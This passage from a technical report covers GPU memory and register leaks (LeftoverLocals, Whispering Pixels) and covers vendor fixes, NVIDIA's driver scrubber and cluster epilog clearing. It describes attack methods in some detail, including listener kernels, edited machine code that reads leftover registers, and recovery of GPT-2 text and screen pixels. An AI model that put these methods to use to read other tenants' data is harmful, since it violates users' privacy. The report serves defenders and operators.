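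Trail of Bits considered the stolen text more than good enough to make out the model's answer, and they published a recording of a session that shows this. They did not report an error rate or how many conversations they tried. The method recovers the model's answers but not the user's questions, although the topic of a question is usually clear from the answer.

A further demonstration in their video used local memory as a covert channel, with one program leaving messages there for another to pick up.

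### Which systems were exposed

Because the attack requires two tenants to take turns on the same GPU, Trail of Bits concluded that many cloud services might not be vulnerable. Its researchers expected any large provider that shared GPUs to use virtualisation products such as NVIDIA's vGPU and AMD's MxGPU, which they believed partitioned the hardware physically. They could not confirm this, but Sorensen wrote in his 2024 slides that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure did not allow several tenants on one GPU.

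On phones, the researchers could run GPU programs from two apps at once only in a few specific cases. A malicious app in the background normally had no access to the GPU, but it could still read leftover data if it came to the foreground quickly after the victim's app. Web pages seemed safe because WebGPU, an interface that gives them access to the GPU, initialises local memory before a page's code can read it. A WebGPU version of the listener read only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces. The researchers noted that this protection slows programs down considerably and could fail because of a compiler bug.

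Trail of Bits observed the leak on multi-user Linux servers and on Windows and Mac desktops. The exposure was clearest on ordinary shared computers, such as a machine with an AMD card that a university department or company lets its staff log in to, and less clear on large commercial clouds. But Sorensen told CERT/CC that the flaw might also affect machine learning in data centres, because the matrix operations in neural networks make heavy use of local memory.

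### Why a separate clearing step leaves a gap

Users could protect themselves by changing every kernel to overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. Di Pietro and colleagues had suggested the same remedy for NVIDIA cards in 2013, although they knew that many programmers never see the GPU code they run. Trail of Bits pointed out that a compiler may also remove the instructions that write the zeros, because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. This is hard to check because programs rarely store the finished GPU code as a file, and few tools can analyse it. Trail of Bits suggested that compilers could insert the clearing code automatically, although this would make programs somewhat slower.

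Drivers are a more natural place for the fix. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers that many Linux systems use, includes a Vulkan driver for AMD GPUs. That driver could already clear local memory after a user's kernel, but it launched a second kernel to write the zeros.

The clearing kernel can run too late, because a GPU takes its kernels from a queue and other processes can add theirs. If the attacker's listener gets in between the victim's kernel and the clearing kernel, it copies the victim's data before the data is wiped. The attacker doesn't have to break anything to do this, because a shared GPU normally switches processes between kernels.

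To close the gap, the GPU must run the victim's kernel and the clearing step atomically, with no other kernel running between them. A kernel that clears its own local memory before ending meets this condition if the GPU doesn't interrupt it partway through. Both AMD GPUs that Trail of Bits tested with Mesa 23.1.4 leaked data.

### AMD's isolation mode

AMD first published its security bulletin SB-6010, *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024), on the day of the disclosure. The company originally expected to release mitigations from March 2024, according to the bug tracker of Debian (2024), a widely used version of Linux, but the first ones came in May.

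AMD's remedy is a new operating mode that prevents processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers when the GPU changes from one process to another. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD's bulletin mentions clearing only registers, although the flaw is in local memory. According to *AMDGPU Process Isolation* in the Linux kernel documentation, the Linux driver runs a "cleaner shader", a small GPU program that clears both local memory and registers. AMD uses the same driver versions to address a separate flaw, described in its *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which probably explains why one mode covers both kinds of memory.

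The two parts of the mode depend on each other. If kernels from two processes are running at the same time, the driver can't wipe all the local memory when one ends, because it would destroy data that the other is using. If the driver waited until both had finished, one process might already have received memory that the other had just released. Running the processes one at a time creates a moment when no user's program is running and the driver can safely clear all the local memory.

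This arrangement also avoids the gap in Mesa's method. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reports that the cleaner is controlled by firmware in the GPU's command processor, the part of the chip that passes incoming work to the compute units. An ordinary user's kernel should therefore be unable to run between the victim's work and the clearing. An administrator can also start the cleaner manually, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, it finishes before the GPU schedules any new task.

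AMD's mode clears memory between processes, not after every kernel. The difference doesn't matter for two users who run separate programs, because the GPU must switch processes, and so clear memory, before either can read what the other left. But a company might serve many customers from a single process, for example by sending all their questions to one copy of a model. The mode would then not clear memory between one customer's request and the next.

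### The cost in speed

AMD expects the mode to slow the GPU down when several processes would otherwise have run at once, with a greater slowdown the more processes there are. For example, four programs that can each use only a quarter of the compute units could fill the GPU together. If they take turns, three quarters of the GPU is idle at any moment and the work takes about four times as long. Taking turns slows the work much less if each program can fill the GPU alone. The clearing itself adds a smaller delay each time the GPU switches processes.

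The bulletin contains no measurements of either effect. According to the driver patch description quoted by Phoronix, the cleaner "helps improve GPU performance and resource utilization" by cleaning up after each program. Any such gain seems unlikely to outweigh the loss from running processes one at a time, and AMD's warning in the bulletin is probably the better guide for an administrator.

An administrator can divide some AMD GPUs into partitions, and Linux has a separate isolation switch for each. The administrator could therefore turn isolation on for a partition that several users share and leave it off for one that belongs to a single user. For a computer with one user at a time, the same documentation suggests having the login software run the cleaner whenever somebody logs out. This slows running programs by almost nothing, but it does not protect two users who are logged in together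 from each other.

### Versions and dates for data-centre GPUs

AMD sells its data-centre GPUs under the Instinct brand. The bulletin gives separate remedies for virtual machines that share a GPU and for processes that run directly on a server or inside the same virtual machine. For those processes, the fix is part of ROCm, AMD's software platform for GPU computing.

| GPU | Between virtual machines | Between processes on a server or in one virtual machine |
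|---|---|---|
| MI210 | Host driver 7.0.5 with MU4 firmware, 9 June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1, 20 December 2024 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1, 20 December 2024 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4, 6 November 2024 |
| MI300X | Host driver update, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4, 6 November 2024 |

The bulletin does not date the ROCm versions. *AMD Graphics Driver Vulnerabilities – February 2026* (AMD, 2026) gives the date for version 6.2.4, and *AMD Graphics Vulnerabilities – May 2026* (AMD, 2026) gives the date for 6.3.1. Both documents give these dates for fixes to other flaws in the same releases.

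Owners of an MI300X waited almost ten months after the public disclosure for a fix that protects processes on an ordinary server, and owners of an MI250 waited about eleven. The fix that protects virtual machines from each other on the MI210 took nearly seventeen months. Trail of Bits had not tested any Instinct GPU, so AMD's list also widened the known scope of the problem from consumer cards to the hardware in supercomputers and clouds. AMD issued the fixes for virtual machines although Trail of Bits had expected its virtualisation to keep tenants' local memory apart. AMD does not explain what could have leaked between virtual machines, but it evidently thought the existing separation needed strengthening.

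AMD revised the bulletin eleven times after first publishing it. As of May 2026, the latest revision was from 18 July 2025 and updated the entries for Radeon cards. By that July, AMD had released a Windows fix for the Radeon 7000 series, which includes the card from the chatbot demonstration, and was aiming to release fixes for several older series in October 2025. Owners of an MI100 or an MI25 have to contact AMD for support. The bulletin has no entry for the MI325X, a newer data-centre GPU.

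An administrator can't tell whether a GPU is protected just from the presence of the controls. According to Linux Compatible's *ROCm 6.1.2 Release*, that version already had commands for turning on process isolation and clearing on-chip memory, but AMD lists only later versions as the remedy. In May 2025, AMD's developers also changed the Linux driver so that an administrator can keep processes isolated with the cleaner turned off, which leaves residual data on the GPUs.

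### Related flaws that AMD fixed later

LeftoverLocals led some of the same researchers to a second leak, in global memory. AMD described this flaw, CVE-2024-36353, in its February 2025 *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* and thanked Sorensen and two colleagues, as well as another pair of researchers who had reported the same problem. On affected Linux systems, the driver did not sufficiently clear the GPU's main memory, so a malicious process could read values that another process had left there.

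The flaw affected Radeon graphics cards and processors with built-in graphics. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel contains a fix, and AMD released updated Radeon drivers in May 2025. AMD lists the Instinct MI100, MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X as unaffected and does not believe that products using ROCm have the flaw. This is reassuring for a cluster with Instinct GPUs, but it is the manufacturer's own assessment. A department that uses Radeon cards for research needs both fixes, because the isolation mode clears local memory and registers but not global memory.

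In May 2026, AMD disclosed another problem of incomplete clearing, CVE-2026-0427. The GPU's firmware did not properly clean up "shared register resources", so an attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could gain access to them from another. The affected products include the MI210, MI300X and MI325X. AMD had found the problem itself and had released a corrected driver on 12 June 2025. It rated the severity as moderate (4.6 out of 10) and did not specify what the registers held. They may have been control registers rather than the ones that hold threads' working values. Cloud customers usually meet the requirement for administrator rights, because they have full control of their own virtual machines.

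### From a published fix to a protected cluster

Systems that get their software from a Linux distribution may receive the parts of the fix at different times. In July 2024, after AMD had begun releasing mitigations, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the firmware package as vulnerable in every release from 14.04 to 24.10 and marked the fix as deferred. Debian's *CVE-2023-4969* lists the firmware as fixed in its newer release, trixie. In the older release, bookworm, the developers left the flaw open as a minor issue that they might revisit once AMD's changes were easier to identify. AMD submitted the driver support separately, for version 6.12 of the Linux kernel, according to Phoronix's *AMD Graphics Driver Prepares For Per-Queue Resets & Process Isolation*.

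A distribution that marks the flaw as fixed has only supplied software that includes the protective mode. An administrator must still turn the mode on, and users of a shared cluster can't tell from a version number whether this has been done. No supercomputing centre with AMD GPUs seems to have said publicly whether it has enabled the mode. Centres rarely publish security settings in this much detail, so the lack of statements is not evidence that they have left it off.

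Some centres may have little reason to enable the mode. AMD's own research cluster, the HPC Fund, gives whole nodes to one job at a time, according to its user guide, *Running Jobs*. A stranger's listener therefore can't run between the victim's kernels, which rules out the attack on the chatbot, and the mode would mainly slow down users who run several processes of their own on one GPU. An administrator could clear what a job's last kernels leave behind by adding the manual cleaner to the epilog, the script that the scheduler runs on a node after each job ends. On a cluster that lets several users open the same AMD GPU, clearing at the end of a job would be too late, and the administrator would need the full mode despite the slowdown.

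## Data left in GPU registers

*Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) showed that a program on certain Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA GPUs could read values another program had left in registers. The three researchers, at the Technical University of Berlin, released the paper on 16 January 2024, the day Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals. Di Pietro and colleagues had used register spilling to reach global memory in their 2013 register test, but the new attack needs no spilling.

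### How a kernel starts with old values

All the threads on a compute unit share one large bank of registers. When a kernel starts, the GPU's firmware gives each thread a portion of this bank. The GPUs in the study did not clear that portion first, so a register could still hold an earlier program's value until the new kernel wrote to it.

Ordinary programs never read these values, because compilers don't produce code that reads a register before writing to it. The researchers tried reading variables they had never set, but none of the vendors' compilers produced a read of an old register, so they had to alter the GPU's machine code. NVIDIA's compiler can output finished GPU code, which they edited. Apple's and Qualcomm's software compiles GPU code while an application is running, so the researchers submitted a harmless placeholder and then replaced the compiled version. They did this in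 a cache file on Apple's systems and directly in memory on the Qualcomm phone. None of these changes required special privileges. The attacking kernel uses only a handful of instructions to compute the thread's number and copy an unwritten register to global memory.

On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, the attacker could read everything a kernel had left in its registers, including intermediate results. On the NVIDIA card, the attacker could read only values that the victim's kernel had also written to memory, and almost any uninitialized register returned them. This suggests that the old values came from a buffer on the way to memory rather than the registers themselves, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

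The NVIDIA restriction does not fully protect a neural network. Pustelnik and colleagues found that PyTorch and tinygrad both run each layer as a separate kernel. Each layer must therefore write its output to memory for the next one, and that output can leak. The restriction probably protects the weights better, because a kernel that multiplies by a weight matrix reads the weights but has no reason to write them back.

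### Scheduling and remapping

The attacker's kernel has to run on the same compute unit as the victim's, immediately after it. Programs can't choose their compute unit, but the researchers found that all the GPUs they tested assigned groups of threads to the units in rotation. An attacker can therefore launch enough threads to occupy every unit, and some will be queued behind the victim wherever it runs. Short kernels work best, because the attacker can launch more of them and the user is less likely to notice a slowdown. The researchers used the GPU only to copy the registers and analysed the contents later on the CPU.

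A GPU runs threads in batches of 32, and the attacker recovers the register values from each batch in order. Each batch belongs to a larger group of up to 1,024 threads. The attacker can't tell which compute unit ran which group, so the order of the groups is unknown.

Register remapping scrambles the data further. A kernel refers to its registers by names such as r0 and r1, and the firmware decides which physical register each name stands for. On Apple's GPUs, this assignment changed between kernels with no pattern the researchers could find, so values that were next to each other in the victim's kernel were unlikely to be next to each other in the attacker's. On Qualcomm's GPUs, the assignment was predictable, and the attacker could read what the victim had left in register r44.y by reading r44.y in its own kernel.

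The researchers built a covert channel to measure how much data could leak. One application wrote a marker, a counter and a message into registers, and another searched the data left there for the marker.

| GPU | Device | What the attacker could read | Fastest covert channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 and A11 | MacBook Air, iPhone X | All leftover values, in scrambled registers | 413 megabits per second |
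| Qualcomm Adreno 618 | Samsung Galaxy A52 | All leftover values, in the same registers | 19 megabits per second |
| NVIDIA RTX 2070 | Custom-built PC | Values written to memory, from half of each batch | 241 megabits per second |

The speed depended heavily on how many groups of threads each side launched. On the NVIDIA card, 32 groups on each side gave the best result, while 64 sending groups with 8 or 16 receiving groups transferred nothing. The improvement over earlier work on NVIDIA hardware is modest. The researchers describe their channel as the first on a GPU to reach hundreds of megabits per second, but their comparison lists an earlier NVIDIA channel at 24 megabytes (192 megabits) per second.

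### Pixels and a small image network

The paper's title refers to an attack on screen contents. On phones and Macs, an app needs the user's consent to record the screen, but any app can run GPU code. To draw a window, the GPU divides it into small tiles and runs a program that computes the colour of each pixel. This program leaves red, green, blue and opacity values in four registers. Opacity is normally exactly 1.0, so a large number of evenly spread 1.0s indicates that the leftover values are pixels.

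The researchers first drew an image whose colours encoded each pixel's position, which told them how the pixels within a tile were arranged. To put the tiles in order, they used an existing algorithm for solving jigsaw puzzles of up to 30,000 pieces. The result was in greyscale because, after remapping, they could not tell which value was red, green or blue. The paper does not report how accurate the reconstructed pictures were. Its worked example is code for Apple's GPU.

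The second attack targeted a convolutional network, a type of neural network that passes small filters over an image. The first layer's output is the most revealing to steal because it still resembles the original image. The network had four layers, took 28 × 28 pixel images and ran only once. Its first layer applied eight filters, each with its own group of 576 threads, presumably one per pixel of a 24 × 24 filtered image.

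On the Qualcomm phone, the attacker captured 256 neighbouring values in the right order, so the attack needed no puzzle-solving step. The paper reports this as up to 44.4% of one filter's output, which matches 256 out of 576. The percentage therefore measures how much of the filtered image the attacker obtained, not how accurate those values were.

On the NVIDIA card, only the first 16 values of each batch of 32 leaked, so at least half of the image was missing. If a row has 24 pixels, each batch starts eight columns to the right of the previous one, wrapping around at the edge, so neighbouring strips of 16 pixels overlap by eight columns. The researchers arranged the strips so that the overlapping parts differed as little as possible. They print the resulting picture but report neither its accuracy nor any test of this network on an Apple device.

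### Recovering text from GPT-2

The most complete result came from GPT-2, an openly available language model from OpenAI, running on the RTX 2070. Before a language model can process a token, it has to turn it into a list of numbers. GPT-2 looks up the token in a table *E* and its position in the text in a second table *P*, and adds the two rows:

*v* = *E*(token) + *P*(position)

The result, *v*, is a list of 768 numbers. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51.5 million possible lists. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute them in advance and build an index of where each number occurs. The researchers checked the leaked data in chunks of 16 numbers, the amount that leaked from each batch. If all 16 numbers appeared in the same list in the right order, the researchers had found a token and its position.

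They report 100% accuracy, with no missing or false tokens, but do not say how many texts or tokens they tested. Recovering one token took 22.5 seconds on an eight-core desktop, and the index used about 20 GB. Building the index for up to 30 positions took eight minutes. An index for all 1,024 positions would cover about 34 times as many lists, so the tests probably used short texts.

The LeftoverLocals attack recovered a chatbot's answers but not the user's questions, because it targeted the model's last layer. The register attack can recover both, because GPT-2 looks up every token in its first step, whether the user typed it or the model just produced it. Pustelnik and colleagues tested only GPT-2, but they expect the attack to work on much larger models, because those also begin by converting tokens into numbers. In both attacks, the attacker needs a copy of the model.

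### Results between separate processes

Pustelnik and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker and the victim are separate applications. Their covert channel passed data between two applications on all three makes of GPU. They also present the theft of GPT-2's text on the NVIDIA card, and of the image network's data on the NVIDIA and Qualcomm GPUs, as attacks between applications, but they give few details of how they set up the processes. None of the experiments tested for leaks between virtual machines.

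In a later experiment in May 2026, a researcher tested whether one app could read data that another had left in GPU registers on an M1 MacBook Air running macOS 26.3.1. The two apps ran in separate sandboxes, which are meant to stop apps from reaching each other's data. The first app generated a random 128-bit secret and loaded it into GPU registers. The second recovered the exact secret in all 20 trials, according to the researcher's account, reproduced by CIRCL (2026), a computer security centre in Luxembourg. When the second app ran without the first, it never found the secret. The test shows that one sandboxed app can read another's register data, but because the researcher wrote the first app for the test, it doesn't show how often an ordinary app would leave a password or key in a register.

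### Why clearing local memory is not enough

ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* reports that NVIDIA GPUs already cleared local memory between kernels. This is consistent with NVIDIA's statement to CERT/CC that LeftoverLocals did not affect its GPUs. Data could still leak from their registers, because clearing local memory doesn't clear the registers.

Vendors also had less reason to worry about registers. A few lines of ordinary OpenCL code can read uninitialised local memory, but reading data left in a register requires altered machine code. A vendor could therefore have assumed that its compiler prevented such reads. That assumption fails when users can submit their own machine code. Clusters normally allow this, and many people run precompiled GPU programs on them.

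The two NVIDIA findings come from different cards, however. Trail of Bits found only zeros in the local memory of an RTX 4070, while the register leak appeared on an RTX 2070, two generations older. Nobody seems to have published results from both tests on the same NVIDIA card.

### Ways to stop the leak

The most direct remedy is for the firmware to clear a thread's registers before the thread starts. Pustelnik and colleagues thought this would stop most of their attacks. GPUs generally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so users and cluster operators can't make this change themselves.

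A program can instead zero its own registers at the end of each kernel, but the researchers found that this works only on the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. That result fits the idea that NVIDIA's leftover data is held somewhere else. Zeroing the registers is also awkward because the programmer has to modify the compiled code.

The researchers' other two proposals would stop the attacker's kernel from running. An operating system could compile all GPU code in a protected service and refuse machine code from applications, although it would have to trust an entire compiler. Alternatively, it could inspect each kernel before it runs and reject any that reads a register before writing to it. This would require a fast inspection tool for each type of GPU, and the researchers did not build one.

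### The vendors' answers

The researchers reported the problem to Apple and NVIDIA in July 2023 and to Qualcomm in August. By the time the paper appeared, all three companies had reproduced the problem and said they were working on fixes. Qualcomm does not seem to have published a fix or a CVE number (the standard identifier for a known security flaw) that refers to this leak.

In June 2024, NVIDIA published a security bulletin that credits Pustelnik with reporting CVE-2024-0093. This is probably the register leak described in the paper, but the link is unconfirmed because the description mentions only the exposure of sensitive information on Linux. NVIDIA rated the flaw as medium severity (6.5 out of 10). MITRE's *CVE-2024-0093* (2024) lists the affected products as NVIDIA's cloud gaming software and vGPU, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU. The bulletin lists no fix for this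 flaw in the ordinary Linux drivers for GeForce and Tesla cards, although the researchers found their leak on an ordinary Ubuntu PC. NVIDIA may have fixed those drivers without saying so, or may have considered the leak a security problem only between virtual machines.

The 2026 experiment made Apple's response public. The company objected to giving the M1 leak a CVE number because it had already dealt with the problem in the hardware of its current chips. MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the CVE catalogue, decided that the leak qualified and published it in June 2026 as a disputed entry. *CVE-2026-49269* (2026) includes Apple's statement that only "legacy hardware" is affected. Apple didn't deny the leak in its objection, and an M1 computer still had it almost three years after the Berlin researchers' report. The American cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10.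 That score assumes an attack over a network, but the demonstration required a malicious app on the same Mac.

In August 2024, AMD acknowledged that its GPUs did not clear registers properly, although the researchers had not tested any of them. It assigned the flaw the number CVE-2024-21969 and offers the same remedy as for LeftoverLocals, an optional isolation mode. AMD's description mentions only leftover pixels, but its list of affected products includes four Instinct GPUs, which customers buy for computing rather than drawing images. AMD listed the same four for LeftoverLocals.

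### The evidence on data-centre GPUs

No published experiment shows a data-centre GPU leaking register contents. Pustelnik and colleagues chose NVIDIA for their language model attack because large models need data-centre hardware, but they used a gaming card. AMD's list is the strongest evidence that data-centre GPUs are also affected, since a manufacturer has little reason to issue fixes for products it considers safe. NVIDIA's entry for vGPU, a server product, is further evidence if it concerns registers. For the H100, the researchers noted only that NVIDIA's published material on confidential computing did not mention any protection against register attacks.

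The LeftoverLocals test examines only local memory, so a cluster operator can't use it to check a particular GPU's registers. An ordinary CUDA program won't work either, because the compiler removes the read that the test needs. The operator would have to edit machine code for that GPU model, as the Berlin researchers did, and run the test under the cluster's own driver and sharing settings.

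## What drivers clear, and how MIT Lincoln Laboratory clears GPUs between jobs

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes the high-performance computing (HPC) centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US Defense Department. It states that GPUs do not clear their memory before they pass to another job or user, so the previous job's data stays in GPU memory and registers. This seems to conflict with the LeftoverLocals tests, which found only zeros in the local memory of an NVIDIA card.

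The two findings mostly concern different types of memory. Trail of Bits tested local memory on one consumer card, so its result is not evidence about global memory. Pustelnik and colleagues then showed that register values could leak on another NVIDIA card, as we would expect from the Laboratory's statement.

Prout and colleagues argue that a GPU can't detect when it is passing from one job to the next, because the scheduler makes that decision outside the GPU. But the driver handles every allocation and release of global memory, and it can clear whatever a process releases without any information about jobs.

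The Laboratory's evidence may also be old. Prout's slides for a 2024 talk on the same work, *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, cite 2013 and 2014 experiments by Di Pietro and Maurice for the related point that GPUs do not track data ownership. Neither the paper nor the slides report a new test.

### What NVIDIA's driver does with freed memory

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its driver's kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux operating system. The modules come in open and proprietary versions, which NVIDIA says are based on the same source code, so the open code is a reasonable guide to both. The files that deal with clearing carry copyright dates up to 2022 or 2023, and later releases may differ.

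NVIDIA states in a comment in its memory manager code that "scrub on free", which clears memory when it is released, is on by default for the GK110 chip and everything after it. GK110 is a Kepler-generation chip, so the default covers NVIDIA's later data-centre GPUs, including the H100. An administrator can turn off the clearing with a driver setting, and an ordinary user would probably not notice.

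Clearing begins when a process frees a block of global memory or exits. The driver releases the block only when nothing else refers to it, then passes the block's pages to a component called the scrubber. According to comments in the code for allocating and freeing memory, NVIDIA lets only the scrubber's internal allocations skip this step.

The scrubber puts the pages in a queue for the copy engine, a unit of the GPU that moves or fills blocks of memory without occupying the compute units. The queue has a fixed length, so if a process frees more pages than fit, the scrubber waits for earlier work to finish before adding the rest. Pages return to the pool of free memory after the copy engine has cleared them, so a program that needs more memory than is ready may have to wait.

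That wait prevents the problem with Mesa's clearing of local memory on AMD GPUs, where an attacker's kernel could run before the kernel that wrote the zeros. NVIDIA's driver also clears memory in the background, but it is designed to withhold each page until it is cleared.

The scrubber can still fail. If it can't submit all the pages, NVIDIA's code logs a serious error and returns an error code to the part of the driver that requested the clearing. When the scrubber shuts down, it waits for unfinished work, but if that takes longer than a time limit, it logs another error and shuts down anyway. Some pages could then keep their old contents. The driver also clears memory when it starts up, but it seems to clear only the memory it reserves for itself.

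This design is much safer than what the early researchers observed, and NVIDIA probably introduced it after their experiments. The scrubber's copyright dates begin in 2016. Zhou and colleagues recovered pictures from a GTX 750, a card newer than GK110, but with a 2014 driver. If that driver had cleared freed memory as the later code does, their attack should have failed. Clearing memory on release also resolves Maurice and colleagues' objection to clearing it only on request.

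### Promised and observed behaviour

NVIDIA's documentation still states that cudaMalloc does not clear memory. This can be true even if the driver clears freed pages, because a program can free and reuse a block without returning it to the driver. The driver allocates global memory in pages of at least 64 KB, and software above it divides these pages into smaller blocks. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, also keeps freed blocks so that it can reuse them quickly. A program can therefore allocate new memory and find its own old data there.

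Judging by the driver code, a new memory block should not contain another user's data. But NVIDIA's warning leaves the company free to change this. The code also does not protect data when one process serves several customers and reuses its memory between their requests.

| Memory on NVIDIA GPUs | What the documentation promises | What the driver's scrubber does | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
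| Global memory | No clearing by cudaMalloc | Clears freed pages by default | Leaks with drivers from 2014 and earlier |
| Local memory | A lifetime of one kernel, but no clearing | Does not reach it | Only zeros on an RTX 4070 |
| Registers | A lifetime of one kernel, but no clearing | Does not reach them | A leak on an RTX 2070 |

The scrubber clears only global memory, so something else must account for the zeros in local memory. The scrubber also does not protect against the register leak.

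Source code is evidence of what NVIDIA intended, but a bug or an unusual configuration could produce a different result. An operator can check global memory by repeating the early marker experiments between two accounts, with ECC and persistence mode both on and off.

### How the Laboratory separates its users

Prout and colleagues observe that nearly everyone who uses a supercomputer writes code, but few are professional software developers. Much of their code is an early version with bugs and no security features. The centre could try to improve this code and train its authors, but new users keep arriving and some programs are closed-source. The researchers therefore decided to build the protection into the system. The same reasons count against asking every program to wipe its own GPU memory.

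The first GPU measure controls who can open the device. Linux represents each GPU as a special file in /dev, and a program must open this file to use the GPU. When the scheduler assigns a GPU to a user, the Laboratory changes the file's permissions so that only that user's private group, which has no other members, can open it. Users can't see GPUs not assigned to them.

These permissions stop a second user from running a listener on a GPU that is in use, which rules out the LeftoverLocals attack on a chatbot. They don't clear the GPU's memory, so a job's data remains there when the scheduler gives the next user access, unless something else clears it first.

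The second measure reserves whole nodes. Schedulers normally let several users' jobs share a node, which keeps more of the hardware busy. But if one job tries to use more memory than the node has, every job on the node fails. A user can avoid this by requesting a whole node for each job, but this wastes resources if the user has hundreds of small jobs, such as runs of one simulation with different settings.

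At the Laboratory, once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs can use the remaining processors and GPUs. Someone with hundreds of small jobs can still run many of them on one node. Users can log in to a compute node only while they have a job running there. The researchers consider the device permissions unnecessary under this arrangement. Other supercomputing centres have different rules about who may share a node.

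The Laboratory's policy also reduces the number of times a GPU passes between users. A user's jobs may run one after another on the same GPU all day, and only that user can access what they leave behind. The risk comes when the user's last job ends and the node goes to someone else. Several users can also work at once on the login, data transfer and interactive debugging nodes, so device permissions still matter on any of these that have GPUs.

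### Clearing in the epilog

As a third measure, the Laboratory clears data from the GPU by running "vendor-provided steps" in the scheduler's epilog script. Prout and colleagues don't name the vendor or the steps. On NVIDIA hardware, the most obvious candidate is a GPU reset, which restarts the device without restarting the node.

The paper doesn't report testing whether one user could find another's data on a GPU after the epilog. It lists the ways users' data could still leak despite the Laboratory's measures, including file names in shared directories and certain direct network connections. GPU memory is not on the list, so the researchers apparently considered that problem solved.

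The Laboratory schedules jobs with Slurm, as many supercomputing centres do. The *Prolog and Epilog Guide* from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, explains that the epilog script runs on every node of a job's allocation when the scheduler releases that allocation, normally with administrator rights. The script therefore runs even after a crash, unlike clearing code inside a user's program.

An epilog that reports failure puts its node into a "drain" state, in which the node accepts no new jobs. This is the safe response if the epilog was supposed to clear a GPU, because nobody else gets the GPU until an administrator has looked at it. However, the cloud provider TensorWave warns its customers that a buggy script can drain one node after another and bring down an entire cluster.

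On shared nodes, the script also has to clear the right GPU. Slurm can hide the other GPUs on a node from a job, and the job then numbers the ones it can see from zero. In SchedMD's example, the device /dev/nvidia1 is GPU 0 inside the job but GPU 1 in the epilog, which runs outside those restrictions. A script that used the job's number would leave the job's GPU uncleared and might try to reset one that another user was working on. The Laboratory's compute nodes avoid the risk to other users, because every GPU on a node belongs to the same user.

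### Why free memory may still hold data

Some clusters check how much GPU memory is in use before they start a job. Crusoe, a cloud provider that manages Slurm clusters for its customers, describes such a check in its *Node Health Checks* documentation. Before each job, a script confirms that every GPU assigned to the job has less than 100 MiB of "residual memory". If a GPU exceeds the limit, the script drains the node and puts the job back in the queue.

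In this check, "residual memory" probably means memory that is still allocated, rather than leftover data. The allocated amount falls when a process exits, whether or not anything overwrites the bytes, so a GPU could have 80 GB of free memory that still contains a complete model.

The amount of free memory is weak evidence that a GPU has been cleared. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the program began copying when free memory suddenly increased, and a health check would have counted the same increase as a sign that the GPU was ready for its next user.

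Crusoe's check is useful instead for finding GPUs where a process has hung after its job ended, before they cause a failure. The hung process keeps its memory, so the next job may not have enough.

Crusoe's epilog also resets GPUs, but only those that still have memory in use after the job. A job that exits normally releases its memory, so it would usually not trigger a reset, and protecting global memory would then depend on the driver's scrubber. If a reset fails, the epilog only logs a warning. The next pre-job check would catch the GPU if its memory were still in use, but not if the memory had been freed without being cleared.

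Crusoe's scripts may have another weakness. Their numbering puts the reset before the step that kills leftover processes, and NVIDIA's tool normally can't reset a GPU that a process is using. If the scripts run in that order, a hung process could block the reset meant to deal with it. Killing the process afterwards would release its memory, which the driver should then clear.

Crusoe also drains any idle node on which persistence mode is off, so the driver stays loaded between jobs. Operators therefore need the scrubber to be on and working, because they can't rely on the accidental clearing that Maurice and colleagues saw when the driver reloaded.

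### Overwriting, resetting and rebooting

An operator who doesn't want to depend on the driver alone can add a clearing step to the epilog. The simplest is a program that allocates as much global memory as possible and fills it with zeros, but Maurice and colleagues found that such a program can miss some old data. It would also need special kernels to reach local memory and registers, and zeroing the registers did not stop the leak on Pustelnik and colleagues' NVIDIA card.

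A reset affects more of the chip, but in the 2014 tests neither a reset nor a soft reboot, which leaves the power on, erased global memory when ECC was off. The tests did not cover local memory or registers, the two places where the Laboratory is worried about leftover data, so they don't show whether a reset clears them.

A hard reboot is the most dependable step because memory chips lose their contents without power, whatever the driver or ECC does. But it takes the node out of service for much longer than the other steps, and any other user's job on the node would have to end first.

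Newer GPUs may clear more at start-up, at least in some configurations. In *gpu*, Wang (2025) proposed a patch for Nova, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, that runs a scrubber before any other firmware when vGPU support is on. Wang's reason was that the firmware otherwise hangs during start-up. As with ECC in 2014, the clearing meets a technical need and is not described as a security measure, so operators can't assume that an ordinary reboot does the same.

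| Step | What it reaches | How it can fail | What then happens to the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver clearing | Global memory that a process has released | An administrator turned it off, or the driver couldn't submit the work | It stays in service unless another check finds the error |
| Overwriting in the epilog | The global memory that the program can obtain | Gaps in the allocation, or a hung process that still holds memory | It drains if the script reports failure |
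| GPU reset | The GPU's working state, and global memory in the 2014 tests with ECC on | A process is still using the GPU | It drains or stays in service, depending on the script |
| Soft reboot | Global memory in the 2014 tests with ECC on | Old data survives with ECC off | It is unavailable until it restarts |
| Hard reboot | All of the GPU's memories | The node doesn't come back | It is unavailable until someone repairs it |

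The table's second row applies only if the program notices the problem. A program that fails to obtain some of the memory may still finish normally and report success, and Slurm would then give the node to the next user. A careful script would compare the amount of memory it overwrote with the GPU's total capacity, allowing for what the driver reserves, and report failure if too much was missing.

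The epilog should first kill any process the job left behind, because live processes hold memory and can block a reset. It can then reset or overwrite the GPU. An operator who wants evidence of clearing could finish by allocating the memory again and checking it for nonzero values, though this doesn't test the registers.

### How long overwriting takes

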